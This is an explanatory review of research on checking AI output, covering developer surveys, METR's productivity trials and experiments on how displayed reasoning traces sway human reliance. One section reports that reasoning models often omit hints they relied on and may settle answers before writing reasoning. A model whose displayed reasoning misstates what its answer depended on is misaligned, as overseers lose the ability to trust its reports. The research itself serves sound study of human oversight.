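### Why nearly correct code is expensive

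When a program crashes, the programmer notices at once, and the error message usually gives the line where it happened. Nearly correct code runs and produces believable results, so the programmer does not know whether it contains an error, or where. If one line in 200 is wrong, correcting it may take a minute, but checking for it by reading means reading all 200 lines, which takes just as long when the code is correct.

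Suppose a piece of code takes an hour to write by hand, and a tool gets it right 60% of the time. If every failure is an immediate crash, the programmer can run the code in a minute and rewrite it if it crashes, which takes 25 minutes on average. If the failures are instead code that is almost right, the programmer has to read the output carefully for 40 minutes every time, then spend another five minutes fixing any error. The average rises to 42 minutes, and even at 95% accuracy it is still just over 40.

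### What reading catches that running does not

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 users of AI coding assistants in Bangladesh, most of them software developers, and observed 14 developers building a small web application with their usual AI tools. In the survey, 73% said they checked AI-generated code by running it and looking at the output, and 66% said they worked through the logic in their heads. Only 27% said they used unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program.

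A quarter read every line thoroughly before running the code. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. About half of the people with at least eight years of programming experience read the code thoroughly, compared with roughly one in ten of the rest.

The developers described several errors that had survived a working demonstration:

- A fix silently disabled input validation, the part of a program that rejects bad entries. The program still worked for anyone who typed in sensible data.
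- A server and the web page that used it came to expect data in different formats. The mismatch caused trouble only in parts of the program that the demonstration had not reached.
- An AI tool installed out-of-date packages, the ready-made code on which a program depends. The program ran at first but could break later.

Latif and colleagues argue that running the code could not have revealed these errors, and that only people who had set aside time to read it caught them. This is too strong for the disabled validation, which anyone who typed in a bad entry would have noticed. Reading the code helps because it shows how the program will handle entries that nobody thought to try.

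In the survey, 99% of respondents had at some point accepted AI-generated code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Respondents who read the code more carefully reported this less often (correlation −0.53). But they rated both their own reading and their own mistakes, so generally careful people may have had fewer bugs for other reasons. The survey also doesn't compare the 99% with a figure for handwritten code, which contains subtle bugs too.

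Reading the code also helped developers find their way around it. Latif and colleagues asked the 14 developers to explain, fix or change part of the application they had just built. Those who had written or deliberately read the relevant code went straight to the right file, while some of the others could not find it. Two developers who had typed almost none of the code were just as quick. Their teams had given the AI written instructions to follow the house style, so they already knew where everything would be. A team can therefore make AI-generated code easier to check without writing more of it by hand.

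Many of the developers did some work themselves from the start, especially setting up projects, designing databases and writing login systems. This looks sensible, since choosing the right package takes a few minutes at the beginning and a bad choice can be hard to trace months later. Others made small fixes by hand because describing the change to the AI would have taken longer.

One developer made the opposite mistake, accepting code he doubted because he had already paid for the AI to generate it and did not want to waste the money. The money was gone whether he kept the code or not, so it was no reason to accept a likely bug. He risked over-relying on the AI even though he did not trust its output.

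### Tests and source links

An automatic test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite is a collection of such tests that a programmer can rerun after every change. In the near-miss example, suppose the suite takes one minute to run and catches 80% of the wrong versions, and a failed test lets the programmer find and fix the error in ten minutes. The average time then falls from 42 minutes to about four.

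The suite misses the other 20% of wrong versions, so 8% of all the code goes out with an error. Reading everything is worth the additional 38 minutes only if an undetected error would cause more than about eight hours of work. A programmer might therefore rely on the tests for an internal report but also read every line of code that handles payments. Without the suite, the programmer would have to read both or take a much larger risk.

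Writing tests takes time, but one suite can check hundreds of later changes. Ardan Labs reports that 58% of respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey used AI to write or improve tests. Having AI write both the code and its tests is risky because the same misunderstanding can end up in both. In the November returns example, if the assistant had also written a test that counted units instead of distinct products, its wrong code would have passed.

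The analyst could avoid this by supplying the expected answer. A file with one order for three units of a single product, all returned in November, should give a count of 1. If the assistant's code gives 3, the analyst has found the error in about a minute without rebuilding the analysis or reading the code. A correct answer would not prove the rest of the analysis was right, but a few more small files could check for other likely mistakes, such as including returns from October orders.

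Users often cannot test a factual claim by running anything, but they can check it against a linked source. If an AI answer includes the claim that a command option turns off logging, a link to the right page of the manual lets a security analyst confirm it in seconds. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources.

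Many answers refer to evidence without providing it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed chatbot conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. Among the answers that made a checkable claim and received a relevant reply, 32% mentioned research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% included a written web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links that users saw, so the true share could be higher. Users visibly questioned or disputed 29% of these answers. The data do not show how many people opened a link or checked elsewhere.

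A link helps an analyst check an answer only if the analyst opens it and the page supports the claim. Biswas and Lin cite experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also one in which citations increased trust even when the sources gave the answer only weak support.

### METR's trials of programming speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI saved experienced programmers time overall. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. They expected to finish most of the tasks in an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

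The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. On AI-assisted tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

On these figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes spent reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. Without those 11 minutes, the task would still take about 108, so rechecking accounts for only part of the slowdown. The developers also spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and trying suggestions they later discarded.

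The low acceptance rate does not show under-reliance, because the rejected suggestions may have been wrong. The developers also knew their projects well and could spot problems that the AI could not. Their clearer mistake was to keep using the tool without noticing that it slowed them down. In a later note on the trial, METR (2025) called people's inability to estimate AI's effect on their speed a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself.

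METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). METR (2026) estimates that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more.

Both estimates may be too low. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that some developers relied on AI so heavily that they refused to do the tasks the experiment required them to complete without it, so the results may leave out the people and tasks that would have benefited most. METR thinks AI probably did speed up open-source developers by late 2025, but says it cannot tell from its data by how much.

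The 19% slowdown and the 44% acceptance rate come from models that developers have since replaced, as do the eSentire results, which used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. None of these figures therefore shows how often a programmer or security analyst should reject a current model's output. Some reasons for checking have changed less. A better model still cannot account for a customer's planned maintenance unless someone supplies that information, and a model that writes more code at once leaves the programmer more to read.

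People's own estimates are a poor substitute for new trials. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work, on average, 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. To find out whether rechecking is worthwhile, a team could instead time it on a random sample of tasks and count the errors it finds that tests had missed.

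## Experiments on showing a model's reasoning

A programmer can check code by running it, but someone who receives a price estimate, a hiring recommendation or the answer to an exam question often has only the answer and whatever text the model displays with it. Several recent experiments measured how that text affects people's decisions. In most of them, people accepted more of the AI's answers when they could see its reasoning. There is less evidence that seeing the reasoning helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

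### Persuasion and discrimination

Showing a model's reasoning can change how often people accept its correct answers and how often they reject its wrong ones. If the reasoning is merely persuasive, people accept more answers of both kinds, so they reject fewer wrong ones. If it helps them tell correct answers from wrong ones, either rate can rise without a matching fall in the other.

Accuracy alone does not reveal which of these has happened. With *p* again standing for the chance that the tool is right, the change in accuracy is

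*p* × (rise in correct answers accepted) − (1 − *p*) × (fall in wrong answers rejected).

Suppose a display of the tool's reasoning makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the tool is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. If it is right half the time, accuracy stays the same, and if it is right a quarter of the time, accuracy falls by 5 points. A firm could therefore add a display, see better decisions and wrongly conclude that its staff had learned to spot errors, when they were only accepting more answers.

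### Used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 real listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right about 75% of them.

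One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The others also saw a written explanation, two separate AI verdicts (one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications), or both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

| Display | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
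| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |
| *Accepting everything* | *100%* | *0%* | *75%* |

Appropriate reliance (the last column) was five points higher with the richest display than with the plainest. But people followed correct advice about ten points more often and caught wrong advice about eight points less often, almost as if they had agreed more with all advice, right or wrong. If people always responded this way, the richest display would improve decisions when the AI was right more than about 47% of the time and worsen them when it was right less often.

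No group did as well as it would have by accepting every AI verdict. Participants overrode 30.5% of the verdicts, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Still, the overrides were not obviously unreasonable. Participants had some evidence of their own in the photographs, and nobody told them after each car whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn how good the AI was.

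Showing the separate verdicts changed behaviour only when the two agreed. In those cases, it raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had selected the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, which means that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

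Participants could not have known that, and agreement between two assessments is usually a good sign. It is a weaker sign when one model produced both, since it can make the same mistake twice. The chest X-ray readers who treated an AI's opinion of an image as independent of their own made a similar error. Participants who saw a conflict also had no help interpreting it, because each explanation gave reasons only for its own verdict, and none covered why the photographs and the specifications led to different verdicts.

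### A fact the AI did not have

The car buyers had the same information as the AI. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested what happens when people have information the AI lacks. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers and learned what the company was looking for from ten past hiring decisions. They saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience, made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

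After 20 candidates, participants began to see a third rating, for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI never had this rating. One group saw no reasoning, only a notice that the AI was thinking. Another group saw one line of argument, and the third group saw three lines of argument.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, two ratings | Agreed with the AI, three ratings | Accuracy gained from the third rating |
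|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues call this agreement "trust", although it measures behaviour. In the first half, more agreement was likely to help, because they designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than a person with the same two ratings. In the second half, a person with all three ratings was more accurate than the AI. Participants in every group responded by agreeing less, but agreement fell by about 9 points in the groups that saw reasoning and by 11.5 points in the group that did not.

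A smaller gain may not mean a worse result. If the reasoning had already helped people in the first half, they would have started higher and had less to gain from the third rating. Chen and colleagues give the gains as numbers but show each group's final accuracy only in charts. However, the agreement figures limit how much of the smaller gain a higher start can explain.

In a yes-or-no task, someone who agrees with the AI about two more candidates in every hundred can get at most two more right, unless they also become better at rejecting its wrong recommendations. In the first half, people who saw extensive reasoning agreed with the AI 2.0 percentage points more often than those who saw none. If they were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations, their accuracy was at most 2.0 points higher. Their accuracy then improved by 3.2 points less, so they must have finished at least 1.2 points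 behind. The same calculation puts people who saw brief reasoning at least 0.7 points behind. It also implies that most of the extra agreement in the second half was with wrong recommendations (at least 2.8 of the 4.4 points for extensive reasoning).

The display probably did cause over-reliance, but it lowered people's accuracy by between about one and three points, while the third rating raised every group's accuracy by at least 15 points. People still used what they knew, but slightly less.

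The text may also have been more persuasive than a real trace. Chen and colleagues had a model condense Gemini's reasoning. They asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the extensive version, and a single argument with an unambiguous conclusion in the brief one. They note that a model's reasoning normally contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, which might have made readers more cautious.

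Their example shows how convincing the edited version can be. The candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience, and the AI recommended rejection because the company had turned down an earlier candidate with the same experience and a 4 for education. But in another of the ten past decisions, the company had hired someone with a 4 for education and less experience. The decisions look inconsistent at least partly because they also depended on personality fit. Someone who could see the personality fit rating had good reason to question the comparison, but nothing in the text would have prompted them to.

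### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared showing people a raw trace with showing them several alternatives. The participants, high-school graduates in five groups of about 25, judged answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that makes its full trace available, and half were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

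One group saw only the answer. The other groups saw the answer with either the raw trace, a summary of the trace, an after-the-fact explanation of why the answer was right, or a text that argued both for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues report the share of correct answers people accepted and the share of all judgements that were right. Half the answers were wrong, so the share of all judgements that were right is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. The share of wrong answers caught can therefore be calculated from the two reported figures.

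| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Judgements right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative, and that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers do not support this contrast. People who saw the raw trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and caught only two points fewer of the wrong ones. In the car experiment, the two changes were nearly equal. Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, in which people caught 46% of the wrong answers whether or not they saw the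 trace.

The paper's measure of false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was also lower with the raw trace (41.9%) than with no explanation (47.3%). On these figures, the trace mostly reduced under-reliance and left over-reliance about the same.

Showing the arguments for and against raised both rates, which no other display clearly did. Compared with the raw trace, it led participants to reject more correct answers but accept fewer wrong ones, so the two displays tied on overall accuracy. The better choice depends on which mistake is worse. An analyst who would lose an hour by rejecting a correct figure but lose a client by sending out a wrong one should prefer the arguments for and against.

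These results come from a small number of people. Each figure in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is roughly ten points. Chance could just about explain why trace readers accepted more correct answers, and it could easily explain the differences in how many wrong answers were caught. The main text reports no significance tests. The tool tested was also wrong half the time, unlike most tools that a company would pay for.

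Participants' opinions of the displays suggest that a raw trace might help because a muddled one serves as a warning, which is lost when the model is asked to write a tidy defence of its answer. In 56.5% of cases, participants said the trace helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (56% of the time, compared with 67%).

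The arguments against an answer had a different weakness. In the paper's example, the answer was correct, so the model could only list possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign in one integral that would have changed the result from option A to option B. Someone who can work out that integral can settle the question in a minute or two, but anyone else has to take this claim on faith too. Still, a reason to doubt seems to help in other settings too. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a note on why an AI might be wrong helped people who had high trust in it.

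The benefit also depended on what people already knew. Those who were unsure of a problem, or could not solve it, judged better with any kind of display than with none. Those who said they knew the answer at once were right 80% of the time with no explanation, 64% with the raw trace and 62% with arguments for and against. The groups in this last comparison were very small, but the result makes sense. People who already know how to check an answer gain less from reading a long text, which may also talk them out of a correct judgment.

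### Trivia players and surface cues

People who know their subject can do very well with AI advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 1,440 decisions by 23 experienced trivia players, who competed in teams for small prizes. For each question, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

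The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking a correct AI answer when there was one. The players missed correct help in 3.9% of the cases where they could have used it, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two situations were about equally common, so under-reliance was the more frequent mistake, though both were rare.

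One likely reason is that trivia players, unlike the used-car buyers, can easily recognise a correct answer. A player who cannot recall a name may know that it fits the clues as soon as someone suggests it, so checking takes almost no effort.

The explanations do not seem to have helped much. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for changing their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%. They may have been influenced by things they did not mention, but they had good reason to ignore the confidence scores, since choices based on them were right only about half the time.

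Agreement could also mislead these players. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one abandoned it more than 10% of the time.

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted that an answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Players tended instead to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or used much the same words as the question. Reliance on specific evidence in the question was the only feature among the top predictors of both.

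In one match, an AI with 95% confidence repeated the team's answer, while the other disagreed with 80% confidence. A player preferred the second AI's citation, which came from the text of the question, and the team switched to the right answer. Teams also gave up wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues. The explanations were not randomly assigned, so AIs that cited evidence may have been better or had easier questions. Most of the AI teammates ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may write coherent explanations even when they are wrong, which would make coherence a poorer guide to whether an answer is right.

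### Errors that readers overlook

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how well people find mistakes in written reasoning when they are looking for them. Each of 800 people read one AI judgement, and the reasoning behind it, about whether something in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

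| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing a step | 39.4% |
| Containing a contradiction | 69.0% |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% |

Some of the 39.4% of readers who reported errors when a step was missing were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported errors in sound reasoning. Fewer than two in five therefore noticed the missing step. Confident wording such as "definitely" and "without doubt" made people less likely to report errors, but did not change how much they agreed with the AI. People who agreed with its verdict were also the least likely to find fault with its reasoning. Park and colleagues chose moral questions partly because they give readers little to check against, so readers might detect errors more often in a sales report.

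Omissions are the type of error most relevant to private information. If the AI has no information about the warehouse's wrong return codes or a candidate's personality, every sentence of its reasoning can still be true and consistent with the others, so the reader has to notice what is missing. Park and colleagues found that omissions were both the hardest flaw to notice and the most common one in models' unaltered reasoning. This may be why Chen's hiring managers were swayed even though they knew exactly which fact the AI lacked.

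### Reasoning that readers can check

The experiments have had mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports one of the best results for displayed reasoning, on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In this 2026 experiment, people who saw an AI's answer with its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. People who saw the AI's explanations accepted 89.2% of its correct answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, both the highest rates of any group. With explanations by human experts, people were right only 55.5% of the time.

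*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) found that showing people a summary of an AI's reasoning did not improve their scores on LSAT questions. These questions suit this kind of help, because a reader can check each step of the reasoning using only what is on the page. The 559 participants answered ten questions with an AI that was right on five of them. Those who saw only its answers got 6.18 right on average. Those who also saw the summary got 6.11, although they reported more trust in the AI.

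A third group saw full traces and got only 5.46 right. The low score may not be due to the traces themselves, because they came from a smaller, open model and participants had to press a button to see its answer. The comparison between the summary and the bare answer is fair, since GPT-5 produced both.

The two LSAT experiments may have produced different results because participants in the first had more room to improve. Without explanations, they did worse than the AI, so they must have been rejecting many of its correct answers. In the second, people who saw only the AI's answer already did better than the AI. An explanation that mainly persuades people to accept correct answers would help the first group far more. The first experiment's reported statistics also suggest that it had fewer than 100 participants, which makes such a large effect less certain.

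Readers in the Fernandes experiment could not tell whether the reasoning was helping them. All three groups thought they had got about eight of the ten questions right. The people who saw summaries were no more accurate than those who saw only answers, but they took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43. Some of the extra time went on additional survey questions about the reasoning, but even if only half of it went on reading, that was eight more minutes.

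Readers may make better use of their time by looking at evidence from outside the model than by reading its reasoning. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had the full document, some had passages that a search tool had picked out of it, and some had a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well. People with the explanations were also fast, but they accepted too much of what they read and were less accurate, especially when the answer was long. Readers can test an answer directly against a passage, but an explanation is more AI output that they need to check.

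Showing evidence does not guarantee that people act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that splits an AI's answer to a question about research papers into separate claims and matches each one with evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the AI less with this tool than with an ordinary display, but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly. Several edited its answers very little because they were short of time. In the Fernandes study, by contrast, trust rose but accuracy did not.

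### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer

A trace may not be a record of how the model arrived at its answer, although people naturally read it as one.

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects what the answer depended on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this more exactly, requiring information from the question to reach the answer through the trace. The trace must be sufficient to determine the answer, it must include everything in the question that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. If a model would give the same answer whatever the trace contained, the trace justifies the answer but did not cause it.

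In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint has affected the answer, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention it. According to the review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mention their use of such hints less than 20% of the time. Similarly, an assistant at work might adopt a figure that a colleague typed into the margin of a spreadsheet, then display a plausible calculation that leads to it.

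Other experiments test when a model settles on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can continue producing reasoning long after they have settled on one. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers often found signs of the final answer in a model's internal activity before it had written its reasoning, and they could change the answer by altering that activity. With the one reasoning model they tested, they had some success predicting the answer but little success changing it, so the evidence that such models decide in advance is weaker.

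The review in *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes, however, that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and that reasoning models are considerably more faithful than ordinary ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites research in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to get the answer right. A model can probably name a capital city without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to do a long calculation. If so, traces are most informative on difficult tasks, which are also the ones where people most want to see them. But users of commercial models usually see only a summary, which may omit the step that mattered even when the full trace is faithful.

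Faithfulness is also different from correctness, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out. A trace can accurately reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. The assistant that added up the quantity column might report doing exactly that, and its answer would still be 5 instead of 2. Conversely, a model might guess an answer and then write a valid proof of it. The proof would misstate where the answer came from, but anyone who checked the steps could safely accept the result.

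Whether the steps need to be checkable or faithful depends on what the analyst is deciding. To accept or reject a single figure, an analyst needs steps that can be checked against the data, and it makes little difference whether the model really followed them. An analyst deciding whether to rely on the tool for future files that nobody will check needs to know what its answers depend on. An unfaithful trace is worse than none for that purpose, because it describes a careful method that the tool may not be using. A more reliable test is to change something in the file that should not affect the answer, such as the figure in the margin, and see whether the answer changes.

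## Displays that let a reader skim the reasoning and open the detail

A reasoning trace can help people check an answer only if they read it, and many traces are too long to read during a working day. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which a small reasoning model wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on maths questions. That is roughly 11,000 English words, which would take about 45 minutes to read, long enough for an analyst to redo many tasks.

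One remedy is progressive disclosure, which shows an overview first and the detail on request. It suits people who skim, but they have to decide what to open, so they can miss a mistake in a part they leave closed.

### How much people read

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare kinds of explanation in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They answered once on their own, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. About three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

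In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed or ignored the instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The hidden instruction probably makes people seem to read less than they do. It appeared in the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already given the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save time because matching answers are more likely to be right, but it also means that people look least closely when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

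Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people slowed down on hard cases.

All three explanations contained the same information, but people who saw the text took about four times as long to give their final answers as people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the highlighting took about twice as long. The extra reading did little to help people with no AI experience. When the AI disagreed with them, those who saw the text switched to its answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

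People may not open an explanation if they have to ask for it. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the price of an imaginary holiday rental. Each student then received a recommendation from a human or an AI adviser and could request the reasons for it. Only about half did so, and students with an AI adviser asked less often than those with a human one. Many who read the reasons kept their original price, although every recommendation would have raised their expected income. The researchers suggest that people may not expect to understand an AI's explanation. The students had no property to lose money on, so a professional with more at stake might ask more often.

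### What readers think of raw traces and summaries

Readers strongly prefer a short version. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated the reasoning behind answers to five questions about which events overlapped in time. One group of 25 saw raw traces from DeepSeek R1. A second group saw summaries of those traces in under 100 words, a third saw after-the-fact explanations, and the fourth saw reasoning that a simple program had assembled from the relevant facts. The first two rows of the table are ratings out of 5.

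| | Raw trace | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Assembled by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| "No major gaps or missing steps" | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The researchers tested only the difference between the raw traces and the program's version, and it was statistically significant on every measure. The difference between the raw traces and the summaries was about as large, but they did not test it.

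The second row is a reason to be cautious about summaries. A summary of under 100 words leaves out most of a long trace, yet readers thought it had fewer gaps than the original. They were probably judging how smoothly the text read, since gaps are harder to notice in a tidy text than in a rambling one. Bhambri and colleagues also made the summaries and explanations from traces that had reached the right answer, so the ratings do not show whether a summary would help a reader catch a wrong answer.

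### How ReTrace organises a trace

ReTrace, the system that Felder and colleagues built, keeps the original text and adds an overview on top of it. It works in four steps:

1. Software cuts a finished trace at every line break and numbers the pieces.
2. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the numbered pieces into consecutive phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. It divides each phase into smaller groups with labels such as "Correction" or "Try Alternative", and writes a short summary of every phase and group.
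3. The software uses the numbers to put the original text back under its labels, so the second model never rewrites it.
4. The reader sees one block for each phase, with a one-sentence summary. Clicking on a block opens its smaller groups, and clicking on a group opens the original text.

Another layout places the phases along a timeline and makes each phase's width proportional to its share of the steps. Clicking works the same way.

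In one example, a child has half the price of a $100 wallet, and her relatives will give her another $45. DeepSeek R1 works out early on that she needs $5 more, then confirms this by recalculating, rereading the question and setting up an equation. ReTrace reduces these checks to one sentence, which a reader can open. In the experiment's traces, such checking made up 65% of the steps for a maths problem and 88% for a question about a history passage, so a reader could skip most of the text without missing the solution.

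The layout follows the reading habits of four experts who tried early versions. All four read the summaries, then opened only the parts they wanted.

### What ReTrace changed

Felder and colleagues then tested ReTrace on 18 people from a university, 11 of them in computing or engineering. Each person studied three traces, one in each format, and answered questions about how the model had reached its answer. The scores in this table are medians.

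| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's account of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Readers who found where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Readers who judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 | 17 | 16 |
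| Confidence in that judgement (1–5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Readers described the model's strategy better with either ReTrace layout than with the raw text, and they found the tasks easier. The most striking figure in the table means little, because ReTrace displayed the share of the reasoning spent on checking, while readers of the raw text had to work it out.

Time did not differ significantly between the formats, so the study gives no evidence that ReTrace makes checking faster. Felder and colleagues suggest that people were still exploring an unfamiliar screen, or that clicking used up the time they saved on reading. ReTrace does reduce the effort people feel, which may matter if they would otherwise not read the reasoning at all. One participant admitted to giving up on raw traces and missing useful points in them.

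The study also could not show whether ReTrace helps people decide when to rely on an answer, because the problems were easy to check without the trace and almost everyone judged the answers correctly in every format. People can understand how a model approached a problem without noticing that it went wrong.

### Finding the wrong step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested error-finding directly. They gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school maths problems, nine of which contained an error. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the wrong step. Each student used one of four formats:

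- plain text, with the steps written out in paragraphs;
- separate steps, which appeared one at a time with the important numbers in colour;
- code, with one line for each calculation and a panel tracking the values;
- a graph, with boxes for the numbers and arrows for the calculations that connected them.

One problem asks for the floor area of a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with six-inch tiles. The graph links "10 tiles" to a width of 5 feet, "20 tiles" to a length of 10 feet, and both dimensions to an area of 50 square feet. If the solution had wrongly converted the width to 6 feet, a reader could follow the arrow back from the width's box and check that one calculation, without searching a paragraph for where the number came from.

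| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong steps identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between pairs of formats could be due to chance. The paper reports the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which looks like a copying mistake, so the pairwise comparisons are safer to rely on.

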